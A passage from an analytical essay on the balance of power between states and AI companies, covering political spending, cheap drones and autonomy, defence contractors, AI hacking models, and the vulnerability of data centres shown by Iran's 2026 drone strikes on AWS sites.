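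The companies' own employees also limited the spending. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected. The investor Ron Conway regretted having given money, according to a spokesman. Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter. Even when the law allows a donation, a founder may hold back to avoid angering engineers who can easily find another job.

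### Did the money change AI law?

The industry's most consistent demand is a national law that overrides state AI laws, and Congress had not passed one by the election. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The new super PACs were partly a response to that defeat, according to The Next Web (2026). In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with such laws. His executive order was a real gain for the industry, but it cannot repeal a state law.

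Companies have had more success weakening individual bills. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed, and he signed a milder one the next year. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after winning changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. These cases suggest that lobbying one governor with a veto is more effective than campaigning against dozens of legislators. However, both governors had their own reasons to worry about driving away an important industry, so we cannot tell how much the lobbying mattered.

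The cryptocurrency industry offers the best precedent for election spending. The super PAC Fairshake and its allies spent heavily in 2024, including about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. In 2025 Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value. But Trump also supported the law. White thinks the super PACs' influence in Congress comes largely from lawmakers' fear of them. If she is right, Brown's return to the Senate in 2026, after the industry spent $64 million to stop him, will have weakened that influence.

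Pressure does not always work on state legislators either. The White House pressed a Utah legislator to drop an AI bill, but he won his primary in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong AI law in the first months of 2027, possibly with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. The forecast may be too confident, since Democrats disagree among themselves about AI, would need a few Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and would still need Trump to sign the bill. But if such a law passes, it will be strong evidence that the industry's spending failed.

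### Moving between companies and government

Companies can also gain influence by hiring officials and by sending their own people into government. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it had appointed Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as secretary of the US Army two months earlier, to advise it on national security. Driscoll knows what the army needs and who decides what to buy, which is useful to a company that sells to it. *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes an academic who warned of possible conflicts of interest. Federal law bars former senior officials from lobbying their old department for at least a year, but it generally lets them advise a new employer behind the scenes.

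Under Driscoll, the army made executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir part-time lieutenant colonels to advise on technology. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that David Sacks went from technology investing to advising Trump on AI, and that executives of his investment firm are among the directors of the political group Innovation Council Action.

These moves do not always help the industry. Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, had been a senior executive at Uber. A former executive in government may favour his old friends, or may know better how to put pressure on a company. Officials may also be lenient with a company because they hope to work there later, but this is very hard to detect from outside.

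### Is fusion the greater danger?

Some critics think it is a mistake to ask whether the state or the AI companies will win, because the two increasingly want the same things. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the government and the largest AI firms have arranged exclusive contracts and land deals that keep power in a few hands. Scott, in an article first published by Truthout, says the industry resists state regulation but welcomes the state as an investor, customer and military partner. He says the state gives the companies contracts, subsidies and less regulation in return for their technology and expertise. He cites more than $300 million in donations from the technology industry to Trump's 2024 campaign and a committee allied with it.

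This argument, like Bremmer's, explains why the two sides so seldom fight in public. It also identifies a danger that a study of disputes would miss. If a government wants to watch its citizens and a company wants to sell it the tools to do it, neither has to coerce the other, and the citizens are harmed.

But the companies have not got everything they wanted from the president they helped to elect. In September 2026 the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* that Trump dismissed the campaign against AI as a "SICK conspiracy". Each company could still slow down on its own, but it would risk falling behind the others, and the companies could not make the government pass rules that would bind them all.

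The fusion argument is strongest for contracts and data centres, where officials and companies both profit, but much weaker as an account of who controls the state. Musk spent more than anyone else to elect Trump in 2024, but seven months later he was threatening to ground NASA's astronauts. His preferred candidate in Texas lost in 2026. An alliance that depends on one president's goodwill can also end when voters change the government. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Democratic Representative Greg Casar promised before the election to call the heads of the AI companies to testify.

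## Do modern weapons favour states or private owners?

Several twentieth-century writers argued that the most effective weapon of an age largely determines who rules. When only the government can afford that weapon, it can easily defend its monopoly on legitimate force, but it has to be more careful when ordinary people can buy the weapon too. If this theory is right, cheap drones and AI models that find flaws in software could weaken states and might benefit private owners.

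### Costly and cheap weapons

Ten weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima in 1945, George Orwell asked in *You and the Atom Bomb* how difficult the new weapon was to make. He thought that despotism tends to result when the dominant weapon is expensive or complicated, like tanks, battleships and bombers, but that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple, like muskets, rifles and hand grenades. He also thought that a simple weapon helps the weak only as long as nobody can counter it.

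The American Revolution fits Orwell's rule fairly well. Workshops almost anywhere could make a musket, and the rebels' muskets were about as good as the British army's. But the rebels also needed French gunpowder and, eventually, an expensive French fleet.

Orwell admitted that his rule had exceptions, and Mozambique fits it less well. Mozambican guerrillas fought the Portuguese with the Kalashnikov, a cheap and simple rifle. After independence in 1975, they governed as the only legal party until 1990. The rifle helped them against a colonial power, but it did not help ordinary Mozambicans choose their new rulers.

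In *Introduction to Weapons Systems and Political Stability*, the historian Carroll Quigley (1983) distinguished "amateur" weapons, which an ordinary person could buy with no more than a year's savings and learn to use within weeks or months, from "specialist" weapons, which are expensive and take long training. His best example of an amateur age was the United States around 1880, when a citizen could buy a Winchester rifle or a Colt revolver for not much more than $100 and no government had anything better. Around 1100, the best weapons in Europe were the armoured knight and the castle, and fewer than one man in a hundred could afford them. Quigley's definition also explains why the first guns did not spread power, because for some four hundred years they were too expensive and too hard to use.

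Quigley's theory works less well for the twentieth century. He dated the start of a new authoritarian age to 1934, after tanks and aircraft had replaced the rifle as the dominant weapons. That fits the 1930s, but democracy later spread to India, Japan, Spain, South Korea and much of eastern Europe while aircraft and missiles kept getting more expensive. He allowed for delays between a change in weapons and a change in politics, but longer delays make the theory harder to test.

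### How many people a ruler needs

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in 1954 that military organisation shapes society mainly by determining who has "the ability to use violence", according to *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), a summary of his work on the blog Liberty and Power. He is best known for the military participation ratio, the share of the population that serves in war. Margulies, in *Drafting restraint*, defines a similar measure as the military's size relative to society. A ruler who needs only a few thousand soldiers can ignore everyone else, but has to offer people something in return for fighting if the army needs millions.

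In Britain, for example, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30 in 1918, after millions of men had served in the First World War. Stasavage and his co-authors also link mass wars to more progressive taxes and a smaller share of income for the richest.

The communist states of the Cold War are harder to explain. Reason's *Marxists* (1985) compared countries and found that one-party Marxist states had far more full-time soldiers per 1,000 people than Finland or West Germany, yet those soldiers could not vote the party out. Andreski had part of an answer. He also considered how strictly an army controls its members, and tightly controlled conscripts have little power to bargain. The sociologist Yagil Levy adds that some groups convert military service into rights more easily than others. Black Americans, for example, fought in both world wars but still faced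 segregation when they returned.

Technology has changed how many soldiers a state wants. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) studied 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century, because trains could carry and supply them, and that precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth century. Andreski's reasoning implies that rulers have needed their citizens' consent less since then.

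### Nuclear weapons, aircraft and air defence

Orwell was right that the atomic bomb would remain a weapon of states. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and no company or individual does. The US Congressional Budget Office projected in 2025 that American nuclear forces would cost about $95 billion a year over the next decade. Besides the money, a billionaire would need nuclear material, which governments guard and inspect. Nearly all countries have also joined a treaty meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

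Nuclear weapons also give a state little leverage over its own companies, because a president cannot credibly threaten a nuclear strike on a data centre in Virginia. They help indirectly by deterring other states, so a company cannot expect a foreign army to defend it.

Modern fighter aircraft are more usable but almost as exclusive to states. An F-35 costs roughly $80–100 million, so someone with a large fortune could afford a hundred, but the US government must approve every foreign sale and sells them only to other governments. Buyers also depend on the United States for spare parts and software updates.

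Air defence could matter more to a private owner. Quigley defined a strong defence as the ability to say "No" to an order and keep saying it. Castles gave nobles that ability in the Middle Ages, and power in Europe became local and largely private. An owner who could keep police helicopters and drones away from a data centre would have much the same ability. But a single interceptor missile for the American Patriot system costs about $4 million, and the law bars private owners from having such weapons. US law also generally forbids companies to shoot down or jam even a small drone over their own property.

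### Cheap drones

Drones are the best candidate for a new amateur weapon. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers it into the target using live video from its camera. Chiu (2026), in *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*, describes a $400 drone that destroyed a helicopter worth more than 47,000 times as much. This comparison overstates how cost-effective the drones are, because many others miss or lose their signal for each one that hits such a target.

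Zakharchenko expects Ukraine to make 6–7 million FPV drones in 2026 (*Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production*, 2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky put output of all drone types at 10 million a year and set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Most of these are small, short-range aircraft. Ukraine makes only about 300 long-range drones a day and wants to reach 1,000 (Militarnyi, *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia*, 2026).

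Russia's best-known drone is the Geran, its version of the Iranian Shahed, which flies hundreds of miles and explodes on its target. Ukrainian military intelligence estimates that Russia makes 10,000 drones a month (NV, *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*, 2026). *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) gives a roughly consistent figure of more than 100,000 drones ordered for the year. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled*, about 2,000 of the drones made each month are newer jet-powered models, and Russia holds about 10,000 more with piston engines in reserve.

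All of these Russian figures come from Ukrainian officials or media, and some are hard to reconcile. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describes leaked documents suggesting that a new carbon-fibre plant could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise output of Shahed-type drones by 78%. That implies existing production of only about 36,000 a year. The estimates probably cover different models or years.

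The United States has the largest military budget but is far behind in small drones. Zakharchenko reports that the Pentagon plans to order fewer than 200,000 by February 2027 under a $1.1 billion programme called Drone Dominance. The United States has also copied the Shahed drone. Its version, LUCAS, costs roughly $35,000 and was first used in combat in the 2026 war with Iran.

Drones have already helped some weaker forces. Houthi insurgents in Yemen were the first to use the Shahed drone, against Saudi Arabia in 2019, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies briefing by Bondar (2026) with Nicole Errera. The Houthis were not a state, but they relied on one, since Iran had developed the drone. In 1961 Quigley hoped for weapons so cheap and easy to use that guerrillas could revive democracy and decentralise power (reprinted by the Independent Institute, 1983). FPV drones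 come close to the weapon he described, but two state forces use most of them.

One reason is that the advantage in drone warfare comes from an industry that can keep changing the weapon, which is much harder to buy than the weapon itself. Bondar describes how Russia tests changes to the Geran drone in combat, mass-produces the successful ones and drops the rest, often within weeks. Factories work on competing designs in parallel and use electronics from Chinese markets.

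Ukraine's drone industry consists largely of private companies, but its growth depends on public money. Powers (2026) reports in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* that the ministry's purchasing agency ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. The headline is misleading because the figures describe purchases, not production, and receiving 3.7 times as many drones is a rise of 270%. The European Union paid Ukraine €1.2 billion for drones and missiles in October, and Germany has financed 50,000 drones from the company whose drone hit the helicopter.

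Orwell's claim that simple weapons help the weak depends on there being no "answer" to them. A defender who fires a $4 million Patriot missile at a $35,000 drone spends far more than the attacker. Ukraine now also uses small interceptor drones that cost under $2,000, so the defender can spend less. A rebel or private owner who relied on a cheap weapon would likewise lose the cost advantage once the state bought an even cheaper defence.

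### Fewer people per drone

Cheap drones still need many people. Somebody has to fly each FPV drone, and others have to prepare, repair and transport it. Ukraine could not use millions of these drones a year without large numbers of trained soldiers who are willing to fight.

Autonomy, meaning software that does some of the pilot's work, reduces the number of people who must agree to an attack. A force of 1,000 drones with one pilot each needs 1,000 people to agree. If software let one person supervise 50 drones, 20 people would be enough. The drones might cost about the same, but 98% fewer people could refuse.

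Low drone prices therefore spread military power, because many groups can afford a $400 drone, but growing autonomy concentrates it. By Andreski's reasoning, a commander who needs fewer people has less reason to care what they think. If only a few suppliers have good autonomy software, they and their government customers will gain most, but if anyone can copy it, a small group could also fight with far fewer supporters.

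Autonomy has so far reduced armies' need for people, but a fully automated army remains hypothetical. Ukraine has agreed to let up to 12 British companies use its battlefield data to develop AI drone swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with one another. The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts, and an internal memo sets near-term deadlines for this work (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A single command may help the Pentagon buy drones faster, but it would also put more force under fewer officers.

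Quigley also argued that weapons that strike from a distance can kill people but are bad at making them obey, because a soldier cannot adjust the force of a missile as a policeman can with a baton. He overstated this, since many people obey when someone points a gun at them, and a drone that follows a crowd can frighten it without firing. But a drone cannot search a house or run a tax office, so even an owner with a large fleet would need many people to govern a city.

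### What a fortune could buy

A very rich person could easily pay for a large number of drones. The table uses round numbers.

| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| 7 million FPV drones at $400 each | $3 billion |
| Russia's planned 2027 spending on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions | $12 billion |
| China's military spending in 2025 | $340 billion |
| Elon Musk's fortune in October 2025 | $500 billion |
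| US military spending in 2025 | $950 billion |

*Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions* (Fratsyvir, 2026) attributes the Russian figure to documents that Zelensky says Ukrainian intelligence obtained. Loitering munitions are drones that circle until they find a target. Forbes estimated the figure for Musk, the world's richest person.

On these numbers, Musk could buy as many FPV drones as Ukraine makes in a year for $3 billion, less than 1% of his fortune. Several other people could do the same for 1–2% of theirs. But that price covers only the drones, not pilots, transport or replacements.

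A fortune can also be spent only once, while a state can raise new money every year. Musk's $500 billion would have paid for the US armed forces for about six months. Most of it is in shares of his own companies, which would lose much of their value if he began arming himself against the government.

### Why money does not make an army

Quigley once asked a student with a doctorate in economics to imagine the two of them locked in a room with a sub-machine gun and a million dollars, and to choose one. The student chose the money, because anyone would sell the gun for much less. This answer assumed that somebody would enforce the sale, and Quigley replied that if he got the gun, he would leave with the money as well.

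Private owners depend on that assumption more than most people do. Their shares, patents and bank balances have value because courts and police protect them. Owners who took up arms against the state would be attacking the institution that protects their wealth, and a judge could freeze their accounts before they paid their soldiers.

Quigley thought wealth was only potential power, because it takes time to turn into weapons and trained people. He thought the richer side won both world wars because it had that time. Hitler could not cross the English Channel quickly enough to stop Britain and its allies from building up their forces. A private owner preparing to fight a government would live in its territory, so the police could arrive on the first day.

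A private owner would find it hard to acquire a useful number of drones in secret. Ukraine makes an average of more than 16,000 FPV drones a day. An order of that size would need warehouses, many suppliers and a large workforce. Suppliers or workers might talk, and customs officers and banks would notice the shipments and payments. Many of the electronics come from China, whose government could stop the exports. A company can lawfully make civilian drones, but in the United States it needs federal licences to make explosives or weapons, and officials can refuse to grant them.

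A fleet would also become less effective in storage. Batteries age, and Bondar's account of the Geran suggests a design can need changes within weeks of encountering a new defence. An owner who hid drones for two years would have old equipment and no combat experience, while the state could buy the latest designs openly.

Quigley thought force required five things: weapons, organisation, morale, communications and transport. Morale might be the hardest for a company to provide. Google engineers protested against a lawful Pentagon contract, and OpenAI staff objected to a political donation, so probably few employees would join an armed revolt for their employer. Private armies have existed, but many had a ruler's permission.

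A private owner could more realistically assemble a smaller force, such as a few hundred drones and a loyal security team. This force could protect the owner from criminals or delay a police raid. It could also kill important people, which would seriously endanger a state even if it did not put the owner in power. The state's advantage is greatest in a long fight, because it can replace its losses and the owner cannot.

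### Arms makers and their main customer

Governments have long relied on private companies to build their weapons without losing control of those companies. An American arms maker needs the government's permission to export, and its staff need security clearances for secret work. It also has few possible buyers besides the government. Lockheed Martin, the largest, gets nearly three-quarters of its sales from the US government. It could not realistically stop supporting the F-35 to win a tax dispute, because it would lose most of its business and could not sell the aircraft elsewhere without Washington's consent.

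The Pentagon depends on its suppliers too. Mergers since the early 1990s have reduced the number of large American aerospace and defence contractors from 51 to 5. With so few left, the government cannot easily punish one by giving its work to another. The companies usually use this position to get better prices and more time, but rarely to challenge the state's right to decide how it uses the weapons.

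SpaceX has more independence because its Starlink internet service has millions of private customers. The US Space Force also needs its rockets. In April 2025 it assigned SpaceX 28 of 54 planned national security launches, worth about $5.9 billion, and divided the rest between United Launch Alliance and Blue Origin. Those two companies make the government somewhat less dependent on SpaceX, but they could not quickly take over all of its launches. SpaceX in turn needs a government licence for each launch, so either side could do the other great damage.

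Palantir's position comes from software that combines data from many military systems. In August 2025 the US Army merged 75 contracts into one agreement with the company, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The agreement lets the army buy more cheaply and does not commit it to spending the full amount. But the software takes longer to replace as more units rely on it for their daily work. Palantir gets more than half of its revenue from customers other than the US government, so it could survive losing its military work better than Lockheed could.

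Anduril, founded in 2017, makes drones and the software that controls them. Unlike older arms makers, it often develops a weapon with investors' money and then offers it to the Pentagon. This lets the company choose what to build, but its investors bear the loss if the military isn't interested. Anduril raised $2.5 billion in June 2025, but it has several competitors and few customers outside governments. It therefore seems to be more dependent than the Pentagon on their relationship, at least until its software becomes as hard to replace as Palantir's.

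None of these three companies can lawfully attack an opponent of its own choosing with the weapons it helps to build. Their leverage comes from withholding a product or support for it, as with Starlink.

### A weapon that companies develop first

States gained AI hacking ability by a different route, without any government ordering it as a weapon. AI companies trained general-purpose models, largely for commercial customers, and the models became good at finding software flaws that an attacker could use to break in.

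In spring 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Mythos was too good at finding software flaws for general release. It gave access to selected companies and organisations responsible for critical software, including Apple, Google and the bank JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them. The Cairo Review argues that in doing so Anthropic accepted the main argument for state control, which is that some AI abilities are too dangerous to sell like ordinary products.

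The Cairo Review also mentions reports from early June that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, presumably to prepare for future attacks. Its account is second-hand. If the reports are right, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's strongest model three months after the defence secretary had designated the company a supply-chain risk. This did not necessarily violate the order to remove Claude, because the deadline had not yet passed, but it suggests that the NSA thought the model was worth using.

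Anthropic built Mythos, but it would commit a crime if it deliberately broke into a foreign network without permission. The NSA, which did not build the model, has legal authority to spy abroad and knowledge of the targets. Even a company with a powerful digital weapon therefore needs the state before it can lawfully use that weapon in an attack.

Quigley's two categories apply to different stages of this weapon. Training a frontier model is so expensive that it is work for specialists, but using one can be closer to amateur work because the model supplies much of the skill. Anthropic controls access to Mythos, so it decides how many people get the weapon. If a developer released the weights of an equally capable model, nobody could control access to that capability any more.

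For now, a company in this position can decide whose software gets protected first. Foreign governments and small firms outside the chosen group have to wait, with no obvious way to appeal. The US government is less exposed, because developers have agreed to show it some models early and its June order took Mythos 5 offline.

Other companies can affect access too. Reports suggest that Amazon's cloud division told US officials about a way to bypass the safeguards of Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, before the government restricted both models. The Cairo Review predicts that cloud providers will become something like regulators of the models they host.

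An advantage in hacking may not last long. A flaw loses most of its value once users have patched the software, and competitors can often match a leading model within months. Anthropic has also widened access by inviting organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for the newest version of Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). An agency that lost Mythos could probably find a substitute eventually, but it might miss the weeks when a particular flaw was still open.

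The Cairo Review predicts that AI developers will come to resemble arms makers, with private owners, classified work and a duty to serve the government first in a crisis. One important difference is that Lockheed cannot do without the Pentagon's money, whereas Anthropic hardly needed it. To control a company like Anthropic, a government has to use legal orders because it cannot rely on its power as a customer.

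## How does fragile infrastructure shift the balance?

A frontier AI company needs buildings, electricity, cooling, network cables and chips to run its models, though it can do without military contracts. Most of this infrastructure is easier to damage than to replace. This fragility helps a state that wants to stop a company, but does little for a state that wants the company's services. It also lets a foreign enemy hurt both the state and the company, as Iran did in March 2026 when its drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Persian Gulf.

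### What a data centre needs

The restoration times in the table are rough, and a war or a shortage of parts can make them much longer.

| Need | Usual owner | Who can lawfully cut it off | Who protects it | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Cloud provider or AI developer | Courts and regulators | Private guards, police, armed forces | Months or years after heavy damage |
| Electricity | Utilities and grid companies | The utility or grid operator | The same companies, with the police | Hours after most blackouts, over two years for a new large transformer |
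| Cooling | The data centre's owner, often with a public water supply | Water authorities | The same people as the site | Hours after a fault, months if the equipment is destroyed |
| Network links | Telecoms companies and cloud providers | The cable's owner or a regulator | Owners on land, coastguards and navies at sea | Hours or days on land, weeks or months at sea |
| New chips | Private manufacturers | Governments that license exports | The state where the factory stands | Three years or more for a new factory |

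A government can cut off electricity especially quickly. A 2025 Texas law requires new users that draw 75 megawatts or more to install equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them in an emergency. Legislators wanted to protect homes from blackouts, so officials would need another legal basis to use the equipment to punish a company, but it would already be installed.

Large power transformers, which change the voltage between long-distance lines and the places that use the power, are the slowest part of the grid to replace. Manufacturers build most of them to order, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that buyers waited an average of 128 weeks, or about two and a half years. Utilities keep some spares, so a single failure rarely causes an outage that long.

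An owner who loses a grid connection cannot quickly get another elsewhere. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the AI industry's supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) reports that a new American power station typically waits about five years to connect to the grid, up from less than two in 2008. New transmission lines can take four to eight years.

When the grid failed in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, most data centres kept running on diesel generators, but few people could reach them because homes, offices and phone masts had lost power. Spain had lost about 15 gigawatts of generation, some 60% of its demand at the time, within five seconds. Investigators blamed a cascade of excessive voltage and found no attack. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, measured a fall in traffic of about 80% in Spain and 90% in Portugal within hours. Spain's transmission network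 was working again by about four the next morning.

Backup power does not help if the cooling fails. In November 2025 a cooling fault at a data centre near Chicago stopped trading on CME Group's futures exchanges for about ten hours.

Undersea cables carry nearly all data between continents. In February 2024 a Houthi missile hit the cargo ship *Rubymar* in the Red Sea. The crew abandoned the ship, which drifted with its anchor down and probably cut three cables. The Hong Kong telecoms company HGC estimated that the damage affected a quarter of the traffic through the area. Operators rerouted the data, so most users noticed slower connections at worst. The repairs took months, partly because the repair ships needed permission to work in Yemeni waters.

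### A few chip factories

Akimitsu uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to measure how much each part of the AI supply chain depends on a few suppliers. The index squares each supplier's percentage market share and adds the results. Ten equal suppliers score 10 × 10² = 1,000, while a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. US competition authorities consider a market with a score above 1,800 highly concentrated.

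| Market | Score | Largest suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | The largest has 19% |
| Cloud services | 1,410 | The top three have 63% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have all of it |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | TSMC has 90% |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | about 10,000 | ASML has all of it |

The score for models comes from one website that passes users' requests to different developers, so it is only a rough guide. The scores for the chip industry are far higher. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC does most of the packaging that joins processors to their memory.

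Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips is falling slowly. Akimitsu gives it as 92%, a figure from a 2021 study. A 2024 report by the US chip industry's trade association and Boston Consulting Group put Taiwan's share of advanced manufacturing capacity at 69% in 2022 and projected 47% by 2032. TSMC started building its first advanced American factory in 2021 and began mass production there in late 2024, but AI chips made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

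ASML and TSMC are private companies, but the governments of the countries where they operate license their exports. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. China has similar power over some raw materials. It produces about 99% of the world's newly refined gallium, a metal used in some electronic components. China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024 and suspended the ban a year later.

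The supplier of a material like gallium gains little power by raising its price. If gallium makes up 0.1% of a component's cost (an invented figure), doubling its price raises that cost by only 0.1%. But a manufacturer that cannot get any gallium cannot make the component. Akimitsu concludes that the danger is losing the supply altogether.

Losing the supply of new chips hurts an AI company much more slowly than losing power, because the chips it already has keep working for years. But its competitors would keep growing. OpenAI's computing power roughly tripled in each of 2024 and 2025, according to its own figures. If competitors grew that fast for a year, a company that started level with them and could buy no chips would end the year with a third as much computing power as they had. A government that controls chip exports can therefore push a company out of the lead without shutting down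 the chips it already has.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides each of its regions into zones with separate power supplies, so that a fault in one should not stop the others. Its region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had three. On 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, drones hit two AWS sites in the UAE. Another drone exploded near a site in Bahrain and damaged it, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and water used to put out fires caused further damage.

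About 60 AWS services failed in the region, 404 Media reported at the time (*Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*). The failures interrupted banking, payments and other services (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Later in March, drone activity near AWS's Bahrain region disrupted it again (Capacity, 2026, *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity*).

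The length of the interruption depended on where customers kept their data. Most could restart in another AWS region from backups or copies they could still reach, but others lost their data permanently. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore anything held only in one of the UAE zones or only in Bahrain (Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The company had designed its services to survive the loss of one zone, but in Bahrain the damage reached several, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). More than six months after the first strikes, AWS still gave no date for reopening, and the delay had already lasted longer than the Pentagon had allowed itself to replace Claude.

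Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE because Amazon supported the US military. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the military runs an unclassified version of Claude on AWS but has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its work.

The UAE has since changed its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, one of the largest projects of its kind outside the United States. It had intended to build on a single 26-square-kilometre site but now expects to spread most of the data centres across the country, according to anonymous sources in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Officials are considering underground halls, air defences and extra backup power. The first gigawatt will stay at the original site, near an air base that hosts American troops. G42,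 the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned.

Soliman (2026), of the Middle East Institute in Washington, argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that Iran's attacks were meant to frighten investors but failed, and that the Gulf still has cheap energy, long-term state funding and a good location between Europe, Africa and South Asia. The investment firm Brookfield, for example, kept its $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar.

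News since he wrote in May has been less encouraging for the Gulf. By September OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus it was expected to take, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait. Iran seems to have made Gulf data centres slower and more expensive to build, without persuading governments to give them up.

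Soliman also thinks defending data centres is feasible, because about 95% of Iran's drones and 93% of its ballistic missiles had failed to reach a target by 6 May. But Iran had fired more than 7,400 drones and missiles, so about 400 got through. A few hits were enough to close AWS's Bahrain region. A defence that works well for a whole country may therefore not be good enough for a handful of very valuable buildings.

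### Disabling is easier than capturing

The strikes gave Iran no computing power. A government can also disable a data centre on its own territory, where it has gentler means that officials can reverse, such as a court order or disconnecting the power. Capturing a working data centre is much harder than disabling one. The data on its machines is usually encrypted, and the operator often controls them from another city, so officers who occupy the building might be unable to use the machines.

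Even with the passwords, the new managers would need skilled staff. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, most of them caused by faulty hardware. Meta's engineers and software dealt with the interruptions so quickly that the system still did useful work more than 90% of the time. An inexperienced team might need hours to recover from each failure, in which case it would make little progress.

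Officials could threaten to cut power to an owner's AI unless the owner provides a service, and an owner who feared the loss enough might cooperate. But the threat works only while the owner still has something to lose, and carrying it out would leave the AI unable to provide the service.

A weak attacker also has trouble gaining leverage from the damage it does. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote that "the power to hurt is bargaining power", but an attacker can bargain with that power only if it can offer to stop. Iran's first strikes led AWS customers to move elsewhere, which left Iran with less to threaten in Bahrain. The Houthis probably did not intend to cut the Red Sea cables, and the damage gave them no control over the traffic.

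CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* describes how cheap drones let an attacker impose economic, psychological and operational strain while saving better missiles for selected targets. Prolonged strain can help win a war, but it does not put the attacker in power.

### Who may defend a data centre?

Private guards can stop an intruder at the gate, but US law generally bars them from bringing down even a dangerous drone because it treats drones as aircraft, according to Facilities Dive.

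In December 2025, Congress extended the power to act against drones to trained state and local police and prison officers, but not to private owners. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) sets out the conditions. Officers can qualify online to detect drones and warn their pilots, but must train in person at an FBI centre in Alabama to disable or seize a drone. Their agency must normally notify the FBI 30 days before an operation and coordinate with the aviation authorities, which is more practical for a planned event such as a football match than for a surprise attack.

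Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw and Roberti (2026) point out in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* that only 46 agencies had staff trained to disable drones by July 2026. They want the government to open more training sites. The Chamber represents businesses that would like better protection, but the number supports its complaint, since the United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies.

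The *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026), a bill U.S. Senator Tom Cotton introduced in April, would give some owners the power to defend themselves. Trained staff at designated high-risk sites could disable threatening drones with approved equipment. Cotton told CBS News that hospitals, power plants and water works "can't remain sitting ducks". A matching House bill followed in June. The Senate bill requires the government to include nuclear power stations and important parts of the grid. It does not mention data centres, though the homeland security secretary could add them. The power would expire in 2031.

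European governments are considering similar powers for utilities and infrastructure companies (C4ISRNet, *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones*, 2026). The state would keep its monopoly on legitimate force under a law like Cotton's, since the government would still choose the sites, certify the staff and approve the equipment.

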